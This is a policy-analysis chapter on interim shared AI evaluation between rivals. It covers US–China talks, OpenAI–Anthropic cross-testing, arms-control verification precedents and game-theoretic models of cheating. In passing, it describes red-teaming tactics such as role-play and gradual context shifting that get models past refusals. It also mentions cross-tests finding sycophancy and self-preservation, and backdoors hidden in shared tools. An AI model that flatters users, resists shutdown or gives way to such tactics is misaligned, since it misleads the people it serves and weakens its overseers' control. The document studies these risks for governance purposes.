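# Interim shared evaluation arrangements among states or AI labs with divergent interests

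## What interim shared evaluation means

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two rival American companies had nearly agreed on a contract to test each other's models.

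An *interim arrangement* is an agreement that its parties intend to hold for a limited time, or until a fuller one replaces it. The limit may be a date, six months or thirteen years away, or an event, such as the signing of a treaty still under negotiation. *Shared evaluation* is any testing, measurement or inspection in which two or more parties share the method, the work or the results. Competitors made interim agreements to share evaluation of nuclear explosions, uranium stocks and missile factories long before anyone made them for AI.

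Parties can share one of these without the others. The exchange that Bessent described would cover method, so each country would learn how the other tests without having to give the other access to its models. Under the contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, each company would have tested the other's systems, so the two would have shared the conduct of the testing while keeping their own methods. Two governments that each test at home and then swap findings share only results. The choice matters because a testing method is usually much easier to hand over than access to the system being tested. An agreement can also leave out evaluation entirely. When the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, they agreed on an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

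### Evaluation and verification

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do. In a safety evaluation, testers give the model prompts that ask for harmful instructions, abusive content or misleading information, and record whether it refuses, offers something safer or helps. In *red-teaming*, they try to get round its safeguards with deceptive instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both methods and a weakness that Anthropic raised in November 2026. A model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information after the user gradually shifts the context, so counting refusals to single prompts can mislead.

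Two competent teams can weigh the same drum of uranium and get nearly the same figure, but they can reach different verdicts on the same AI model because one asked a question once and the other kept asking. This is a bigger problem between rivals than inside one company, since a party that dislikes a result can always blame the method. An agreement to test AI models therefore settles little until the parties have worked out how to test them. Companies still do most of this testing themselves, before and after release. Some governments have also set up bodies to test advanced models. These are generically called *AI safety institutes*, though several have since changed their names; the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

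The term *verification* comes from arms control, where it means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. For example, if a treaty caps the size of underground nuclear explosions, each side uses its seismometers to check whether the other has stayed under the cap. Testing, by contrast, is meant to find out how dangerous something is.

The two jobs overlap when the promise is about a test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test future models for how far they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. An outsider checking this rule has to establish that the reported score is correct and that the tested model is the same one that is released. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect check would not be enough,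 because someone still has to show that a model that passes the test is safe in the way the rule's drafters intended.

Some agreements have no verification. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included the commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not settled which operations count as major military actions, so there is nothing definite to verify.

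Where verification exists, it conflicts with the need for secrecy, because evidence good enough to convince a rival may also reveal sensitive information. One remedy is an *information barrier*, a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

### Four forms

In a *joint test*, the parties design one test and run it together. American and Soviet scientists did this in 1988, when they measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan to compare their methods of gauging an explosion's size.

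In a *cross-test*, each party tests the other's system with its own methods. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with publicly available models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and support for misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, and the exercise found flaws in both companies' products. The companies wanted to understand problems that their own tests may have missed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A cross-test is easier to start than a joint test because the parties don't have to agree on a common method, but this also makes its results harder to compare.

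Under *mutual inspection*, each party sends its own inspectors into the other's sites, or stations them outside, to check what the other has declared. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles provided for thirteen years of these inspections. American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant in Utah.

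A *temporary freeze with monitoring* halts an activity for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that it has stopped. Iran agreed to one in November 2013. In return for limited sanctions relief, it stopped enriching uranium beyond 5 percent, initially for six months, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, daily access to its enrichment plants. The governments negotiating with Iran worried about *breakout*, a quick move from keeping an agreement to having the capability it limited, and the freeze gave them time to negotiate a fuller deal.

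A freeze on training very large AI models would need something like nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that states could build, some in AI chips or devices attached to them, and others relying on people through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could evade the chip and device checks until research has made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness would depend on how many insiders know of a violation and how loyal those insiders are.

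In practice, arrangements combine these forms. The Iranian freeze depended on inspection, and the scientists in 1988 had to go to each other's test sites to take measurements.

### Divergent interests

Much of this apparatus is necessary only when the parties have *divergent interests*. This may mean only that they want different outcomes, as when one state wants a low limit on some weapon and another wants a high one. They may instead fear each other, so that each suspects an inspector of being a spy and an agreed pause of being a trick. Or they may share a single fear and disagree about everything else. Baker and colleagues expect cooperation between rivals to come from this last kind of case, since extreme shared risks have led enemies to cooperate before. But they add that a state may refuse to hold back its own AI development if it cannot trust that others are doing the same.

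The United States and China show all of these at once. Bessent warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and in the same period said he was open to discussing shared risks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, on the September summit, contrasts a Washington intent on keeping its lead with a Beijing that stresses oversight and human control. That is a fair summary of what the two presidents said in public, but a less reliable guide to what either government would accept, since China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". Bessent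 told his New York audience in November that "our interests will not always coincide".

Companies diverge over money and legal exposure more than over security. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that a rival who can question a model can collect the answers needed to distill it, and that a rival's written warning would be a record of known danger if the company released the model anyway. Ehsan is writing for investors and offers these as reasons a company might refuse, without evidence that they decided this case. Both reasons are plausible even if the companies agree about safety, since a company's lawyers could block cross-testing that its managers favor.

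### Real cooperation and cover

The *depth* of an arrangement is how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. *Real cooperation* means that a party makes a sacrifice it would not have made without the arrangement, and keeps making it when the sacrifice grows. An arrangement is *cover* when it runs as agreed while a party pursues what the arrangement should prevent or reveal.

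The OpenAI–Anthropic contract shows how hard it can be to tell what an arrangement demands of its parties. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, each company would have had access to models the other already sold, through an API (the software connection that business customers also use), and would have promised not to keep the data. Letting a competitor use a product already on the market is a small sacrifice, so Ehsan's worry about handing a rival "privileged access" seems too strong for these terms. A warning from a rival could matter more. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, said that liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. If Musk is right, such a contract would demand very little of its parties until the first bad result, and then perhaps a great deal, and only at that point could an outsider begin to tell what sort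 of arrangement it was.

Cover is hard to see for a related reason. While it lasts, it produces the same meetings, expert exchanges and accurate inspection reports as real cooperation does. During the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, checked the material Iraq had declared, and correctly found it in order. Iraq was meanwhile working towards a bomb in other buildings, some on the same site, that it did not show the inspectors. They learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

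Baker and colleagues account for this problem by dividing AI verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that a state's declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Shared evaluation mostly serves the first task. Two countries could run an excellent joint test on a model that one of them has put forward and learn nothing about a stronger model that its developers have kept back.

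Refusing an inspection can be a visible sign that a party has something to hide. Baker and colleagues note that other states can presume a violation from a refusal, as they do in the nuclear field, or write the agreement so that refusing is itself a breach. This helps only where an agreement gives someone the right to ask for an inspection. Members of a dialogue that only exchanges views have very little to refuse, so they give each other very little evidence of anything hidden.

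Many arrangements, though, are merely shallow, falling between real cooperation and cover. The parties keep the terms and hide nothing, but do what they would have done anyway. Ehsan describes one way this could happen with AI companies, without anyone cheating, in which two dominant developers certify each other's models, make it harder for smaller firms to enter the market, and do little for safety. A shallow arrangement may still be worth having if it gives people in rival organisations a habit of working together that they can later use for something harder. But a government that relied on it for protection would be making much the same mistake as one deceived by cover.

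### How arrangements end

An interim arrangement ends in *lapse* when its term runs out, as the inspections at the American and Soviet missile plants did in 2001. It ends in *rupture* when a party breaks it off, as North Korea did at the end of 2002 when it expelled the inspectors monitoring a freeze on its plutonium production. In *conversion*, an interim arrangement becomes permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The Iranian freeze is close to conversion. It was due to last six months but ran for well over a year, until diplomats finished the fuller deal of July 2015, but many of the limits in that deal also had expiry dates.

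None of these endings shows whether the arrangement worked. The missile-plant inspections lapsed on schedule, long after both sides had destroyed the missiles. The party that breaks off an arrangement may have been cheating, or it may have kept its promises and lost patience with one that did not. Even conversion is ambiguous, because an arrangement that requires nothing of its members is easy to make permanent.

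The following chapters take up these problems in the order someone setting up an arrangement would meet them. They start with whether to join and what to test, then cover access, secrecy and running the test, and finish with how long the arrangement should last, the other side's good faith and how the arrangement ends.

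## Deciding whether to join

A party invited into a shared evaluation has to work out whether it would gain if everyone kept the agreement, and whether everyone would keep it. Game theorists can model both questions with numbers. Nobody knows the true numbers in a real negotiation, but the arithmetic shows which facts the decision depends on.

### The prize for cheating

The usual starting point is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two parties each choose to keep an agreement or cheat on it, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R, and if both cheat, each gets P, which is lower. A party that cheats alone gets T, the highest payoff, and its partner gets S, the lowest. For example, if T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, cheating earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner that keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 against one that cheats. So both cheat and get 1 each,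 although each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement.

Most arrangements run for many rounds. In the repeated game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* covers at length, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. The simplest punishment is the "grim strategy", which the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out: keep the agreement until somebody cheats, then cheat forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement pays as well or better when

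δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

When T is 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If T, the payoff from cheating, rises to 9, perhaps because a weapon that was years away is now within reach, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A party with a δ of 0.6 would keep the first agreement but break the second, even though it gains as much from cooperation as before and thinks no worse of its partner.

δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of the arrangement collapsing within a year cannot weight next year above 0.7, however patient it is. Interim arrangements therefore start with a handicap.

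How long a round lasts also matters. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) replaces rounds with continuous time and a detection lag, the period before cheating is noticed and answered. The condition for an enforceable agreement has the same form as the one above, except that δ becomes the weight a party gives to the moment its cheating comes to light. If a party discounts the future by 10 percent a year, the agreement with T at 5 can tolerate a lag of almost seven years, and the agreement with T at 9 can tolerate less than three. At 35 percent a year, the limits fall to about two years for the first agreement and ten months for the second. Faster detection can thus make up for impatience, and it is often easier to arrange than greater patience.

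### When neither side wants to cheat

Some parties would prefer to keep the agreement and hold back only because they doubt the other side will keep it. This is the *assurance game*, or stag hunt. If R stays at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, but T falls to 2, cheating on a faithful partner yields less than cooperating with it. Each side should then cooperate if it believes there is at least an even chance that the other will. If being let down is worse, so that S is −2, each side needs to be 75 percent sure. S does not affect the threshold in the repeated dilemma, but here it can determine whether a party should cooperate.

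In an assurance game, a party that makes a sacrifice first raises the other's confidence and may bring it in. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same move only helps the other party to cheat. *Unilateral Commitments and the Importance of Process in Alliances* reports studies that put the failure rate of business alliances as high as 80 percent, and partly blames managers who treat every alliance as a prisoner's dilemma and so never make the first move. That explanation is plausible for companies, but moving first is riskier between military rivals, because a state that wrongly thinks it is in an assurance game can lose a great deal before it finds out.

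### A known last day

Agreements with a fixed end date can last their full term. The United States and the Soviet Union (and then Russia) completed thirteen years of missile-plant inspections. Yet one argument, taken literally, rules out every such agreement. In the last round nobody can punish cheating afterwards, so both parties cheat. Since they will do this whatever happened earlier, the second-last round cannot affect the last, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

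*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments cooperate, at least for a time, even though the game has a known end. The paper assumes that one player thinks there is a small chance that its partner can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A selfish partner then has a reason to play tit-for-tat too, because its first unprovoked cheat would expose it as selfish, and both sides would cheat in every remaining round.

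Kreps and colleagues proved that this confines cheating to a final stretch, whose length depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on how long the game lasts. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a doubt of one in ten, their formula rules out cheating while more than 63 rounds remain, provided the players do not settle on a pattern of play that both could improve on. With a doubt of one in a hundred, the threshold is 603 rounds. They note that these limits are loose, and the actual stretch may be much shorter. But the results suggest that the number of rounds matters more than the number of years. Iran's six-month freeze, with daily access for inspectors, gave each side about 180 chances to observe the other and respond. An arrangement with one inspection a year would take 180 years to provide as many.

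A small doubt about what the other player knows can be enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which player A is selfish, player B knows it, and A knows that B knows. If B is unsure of that last fact, the two still cooperate until near the end, because each gains by keeping up a pretence that deceives neither of them. If the only doubt is whether a player might really prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, both players must have that doubt about each other for cooperation to last, and even then both may cheat.

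Uncertainty about the end date can also sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from both sides knowing, and knowing that the other knows, how many rounds there will be. Renewal has a similar effect if the parties will extend the agreement only when neither has cheated. Each party then has a reason to cooperate in the last round of the first term, and with T at 5, a patient party should do so if it thinks renewal is at least as likely as not. This incentive disappears if renewal is ruled out or is certain regardless of how the parties behave.

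Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of fixed length with games that could end at random after any round, and found that the prospect of further play significantly reduced opportunism, roughly as predicted. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that players cooperated more often when the payoffs and the prospect of future rounds could sustain cooperation, though these conditions did not guarantee it. A party that has checked the threshold therefore knows that cooperation is possible, but still needs some reason to expect it.

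### The cost of a long future

Fearon's main argument is that when states expect to deal with each other for longer, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. Before two states can enforce a deal they have to choose one, and they usually rank the possible deals differently. In his model, each holds out for the version it prefers, losing the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more each gains from getting its preferred version, so both hold out longer.

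In one of his examples, each side's gain over having no deal is 20 percent larger under the deal it prefers than under the other, and both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even when bargaining goes as badly as the model allows, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discount by 5 percent instead, the average wait doubles.

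By the same logic, when an agreement will matter only for a fixed time, the parties settle sooner if that time is shorter, because they have less to gain by holding out. This is the best theoretical argument for making an arrangement interim. But if each side expects the interim terms to become the baseline for a permanent treaty, they will bargain over a six-month text as hard as they would over a permanent one.

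Fearon assumed that only two deals are on offer. When bargainers can agree on any compromise and know each other's interests, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's interests, the models allow either quick settlement or long delay. Fearon also draws on case studies in which the obstacle was who would back down, and there was little sign that anyone feared cheating. He urges caution about these cases because states seldom bargain seriously over deals they could not enforce. Instead, they talk about how monitoring might work, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or don't negotiate at all. He notes that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had reached a related conclusion, that states make agreements only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce.

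In 2026, the United States and China exchanged views on AI and then planned an exchange of testing methods. These dealings look much like the first two kinds of talk. If so, they show that neither government yet believes it could check a stricter promise, but not that either is uninterested in one.

### Enough monitoring, but not too much

A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom do this, given how much an arms race costs them. They show that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always find a deal, however much either could gain by breaking it. With perfect inspection, a state that cheated would face the same response, just as quickly, as it would without an agreement, so neither side would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save money. But inspectors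 also see other things, such as where the guards stand, what the factory next door makes and how many shells are in storage.

Their model has two players, a monitor and a host that might arm in secret. Arming lowers the host's payoff by k per round and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which inspection raises. The two sides divide a stake worth 1 each round, so lasting peace is worth 1/(1−δ) to them combined, where δ is the discount factor. If peace breaks down into war or an arms race, the monitor gets M. The host gets O if inspectors have been at work, C if it had kept them out, or N if it has already armed. N is the host's largest payoff. M rises and O falls as inspectors learn more.

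The host must not want to cheat in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)] × [1/(1−δ) − M − O] ≥ δλ(N − O) − k.

The left side is the most the monitor can offer the host for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that the host loses it by cheating. The right side is what the host expects to gain from cheating. This inequality is the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum value for τ.

Neither side must want to break the deal openly:

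1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1−λ)C] ≤ 1/(1−δ).

Here the monitor could take the whole stake this round and then attack, or build up its own arms, using what its inspectors had learned. The host could expel the inspectors and start arming. If the monitor's and host's options together are worth more than peace, no division of the benefits can satisfy both sides. Because M rises with τ, this security requirement sets a ceiling on τ.

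Suppose that δ = 0.9, so that peace is worth 10, and that k = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and N = 8. Suppose also that conflict without inspections would give the monitor 5.5 and the host 3.5, and that inspections shift an amount x from the host to the monitor. The transparency requirement is then τ ≥ 0.74 + 0.25x, where τ is the share of attempts to cheat that the monitor catches, and the security requirement is x ≤ 0.21. If the monitor's spies and satellites alone would catch 20 percent of attempts, a deal without inspectors fails. If each additional ten percentage points of detection also shifts 0.1 of military value to the monitor, the monitor needs to catch at least 91 percent of attempts but the host cannot safely allow more than 41 percent, so no level of inspection satisfies both. If inspectors gathered only a fifth as much incidental military information, the monitor would need to catch only 76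 percent and the host could safely allow any level of detection, so a deal would be possible without either side trusting the other more.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the 1920s and 1930s. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so the naval powers relied on spies and newspapers, and their treaties on large warships contained no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civil to military production. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They would have shown France how little Britain's guarantee against German attack was worth.

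Refusing inspection is not always a sign of guilt, since a party may fear who the inspectors work for. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office responsible for both concealing such work and guarding his life. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of forbidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between transparency and security. That goes further than their evidence, since a government trying to remove Saddam might not have stopped once it was satisfied about his weapons.

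### Learning and leaving

Companies face a similar problem when they share know-how. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine international alliances in detail and found that some partners learned much faster than others and gained bargaining power as a result. A partner has less reason to stay once it has learned what it wanted. Hamel also doubted that a long-lived alliance is necessarily successful.

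Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) argue in *The dynamics of learning alliances* that competition inside an alliance is worst when a firm's private benefits are large compared with the common ones, and that this depends heavily on what the firm does outside the alliance. *Common benefits* go to all the partners together, while *private benefits* go to one of them, for instance when it applies what it has learned in its other businesses. Two AI companies that test each other's models share a common benefit if the tests make both products safer. What each learns about how the other's model behaves is a private benefit, and it is worth most to the company whose own products compete most directly.

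*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) describes how the fear that a partner will learn more than they do can stop companies from sharing knowledge. Its example is Nypro, a plastics moulder that worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's managers blocked closer integration of the two engineering teams because they feared that Vistakon would learn their trade secrets, develop a rival process and then press them for lower prices.

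Suppose a joint project is worth 10, and each side has to spend 3 on sharing knowledge. If neither could use the knowledge alone, they would split the 10 evenly and each would come out 2 ahead. But suppose sharing lets one partner earn 6 by leaving, while the other would have nothing. If the first partner receives that 6 and they split the remaining 4 evenly, the first gets 8 and the second gets 2, which is less than it spent. The second partner expects this, so it never shares. If the first partner could earn more than 10 by leaving, it would leave.

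Arora and colleagues conclude that a stronger partner may do better by limiting its own ability to learn. They cite companies that keep staff who work with partners apart from staff who compete with them, and Toyota, which taught its manufacturing methods to General Motors. They also report that few firms seem to enter alliances intending to race their partners to learn, and that critics of the idea have asked why a likely loser would join. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objects that Khanna and colleagues' framework relies on simple economic models and does not reflect how managers run alliances.

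*Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014), an analysis of 128 technology alliances formed between 1984 and 1987, found that learning between partners rose with the length of the alliance and then fell. If most of the learning happens early, a fixed term may therefore limit learning less than it seems to. It also lets the partner that learns faster plan when to leave.

### Why parties join

The models treat each party's aim as given, but in practice a party has to guess what the others want. Five motives cover most cases.

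A party that joins for *reassurance* wants to know that its rival is not doing something dangerous. It should care more about the quality of the checks than about the formalities, and accept being inspected in return. It has reason to stay as long as the checks work.

Parties that join for *learning* want methods, staff exchanges and a broad scope. As research on alliances predicts, their interest should fade once they can do the work themselves, even if nobody has cheated and the original danger has not shrunk.

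*Delay* is a harder motive to detect. A party that is behind may welcome a pause that stops the leader from advancing, and one under pressure may want talks that postpone sanctions or regulation. Either will probably agree readily to meetings but avoid committing to deadlines. A change in its conduct when its own project is ready would be the main sign of this motive.

A party that seeks legitimacy wants others to see it taking part. It should prefer vague terms and early announcements, and avoid any test whose result might become public and embarrass it.

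In Coe and Vaynman's model, the host has to fear a monitor that joins to gather intelligence. Such a monitor can be expected to ask for more access than the question requires and to object to an information barrier, which would give it only the agreed answer. An honest monitor might also object if it didn't trust the barrier, so an objection is only a clue. The monitor's reaction to an offer to test the barrier together would be better evidence of its motive.

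A government can have several of these motives at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims in arms negotiations, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Asking which of a government's motives would survive a change in circumstances, such as a technical breakthrough or a new government, may therefore be more useful to a partner than looking for its "real" motive.

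### Where the models fail

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles show why disagreements within a government matter. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The Soviet Union had refused because its military warned that inspectors would learn Soviet secrets. In the second round of talks, according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, and Soviet objections eased. American negotiators had meanwhile narrowed the inspections they wanted. The improved proposal was a technical achievement, but the Soviet change of mind came from an argument inside the government, which a model of the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker would not have predicted.

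The models also assume that a party caught cheating is punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If this is even half right, cooperation is harder to sustain than the models imply. Suppose a cheat faces only an even chance of punishment after each round. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when T is 5, and from 0.75 to 0.86 when T is 9. A party that expects its partners to leave cheating unpunished should treat the arrangement as weaker than its text suggests. It should also ask whether it would punish cheating itself.

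False alarms are a separate problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a monitor may miss cheating but never accuses an innocent host. This is reasonable for battleships, which are either being built or not. It is much less reasonable for AI models, because the verdict depends heavily on how they are tested. Under the grim strategy, one mistaken verdict would end cooperation permanently. More forgiving strategies avoid this but give a real cheat a second chance. Before joining an arrangement to test AI, a party therefore needs to know which findings would count as a breach and who would decide. Otherwise it cannot estimate τ or know what it would be punished for.

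## Choosing what to test: the United States and China on AI

How much a party risks by joining an arrangement depends largely on what it agrees to test. A good subject for rivals is a danger that both fear. If only one fears it, the other is testing as a favour and will probably stop when that becomes a burden. The testing method should be one that neither side guards closely, and neither should be able to use the result against the other.

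In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that this was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The exchange also produced no assessment of either country's arsenal. AI testing is more awkward because every test produces a finding about somebody's product, and a rival can cite an unfavourable finding to justify a ban or win customers.

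### Four areas of work, four risks

Bucknall and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, assessed which technical safety work rivals could share. They considered four risks of cooperation. It might speed up the development of dangerous AI everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It might also expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, two countries that jointly estimated how much AI could help hackers damage their digital infrastructure would have to describe that infrastructure to each other. Finally, it might give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

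They applied these risks to four areas of work. *Verification* research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. *Protocols* are written procedures and best practices. *Infrastructure* means shared software or computers for safety research, and *evaluations* are methods for testing the models themselves. Their ratings were:

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
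|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols do best because the parties are mostly writing down what they all already know. Verification comes close behind. Its main danger is that a partner could hide a flaw in the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would counter this by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

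Sharing evaluation methods is risky because testers and developers use some of the same techniques. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find the most a model can do, and developers use them to improve their products. A government that explains its best testing methods to a rival may therefore help the rival build a stronger model. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress. In biology, chemistry and nuclear physics, the test questions themselves can contain expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

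The ratings are expert judgements and cover only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of working in each area, and they warn against reading the ranking as advice to avoid evaluations. Protocols are safe because a rival learns little that is new from them, but for the same reason an agreement on protocols may change little. A government that chose a subject only by risk would tend to end up with a shallow arrangement.

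The ranking also leaves out large differences within each area. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals could test whether a model produces false or biased content without revealing military secrets. But Washington and Beijing disagree about which political statements are false, so these tests would fail anyway. Testing in several languages looks more promising. Each side has people who can judge whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Chinese, and both would want to know.

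### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

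Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI's risks, while Beijing saw it as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. Delegations with such different aims would struggle to choose anything to test, because a technical expert wants to know which failure to look for, while a diplomat may be satisfied if the meeting goes well.

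In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, which goes further than the leaders' published wording. The two sides could agree partly because neither can plausibly want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and partly because the statement required no test method and produced no test results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it was still the only concrete understanding between the two governments on AI in mid-2026.

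Contact lapsed after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving advanced AI multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing.

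When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI, which China confirmed a few days later. Both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Rivals can discuss a danger from third parties more easily than a danger from each other because neither has to admit to anything.

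Asia Society doubted that the presidents' support would be enough. It thought each government needs agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on what they find. Without them, it wrote, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has the added difficulty that its senior officials may change every four years.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

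*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that the planned talks would be the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. They took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade talks between Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after its account of the other discussions. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

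Responsibility for AI safety had therefore moved from security officials and diplomats to tariff negotiators. The subject gained regular meetings and two powerful sponsors, but the officials now in charge of it had the most reason to trade it for something else.

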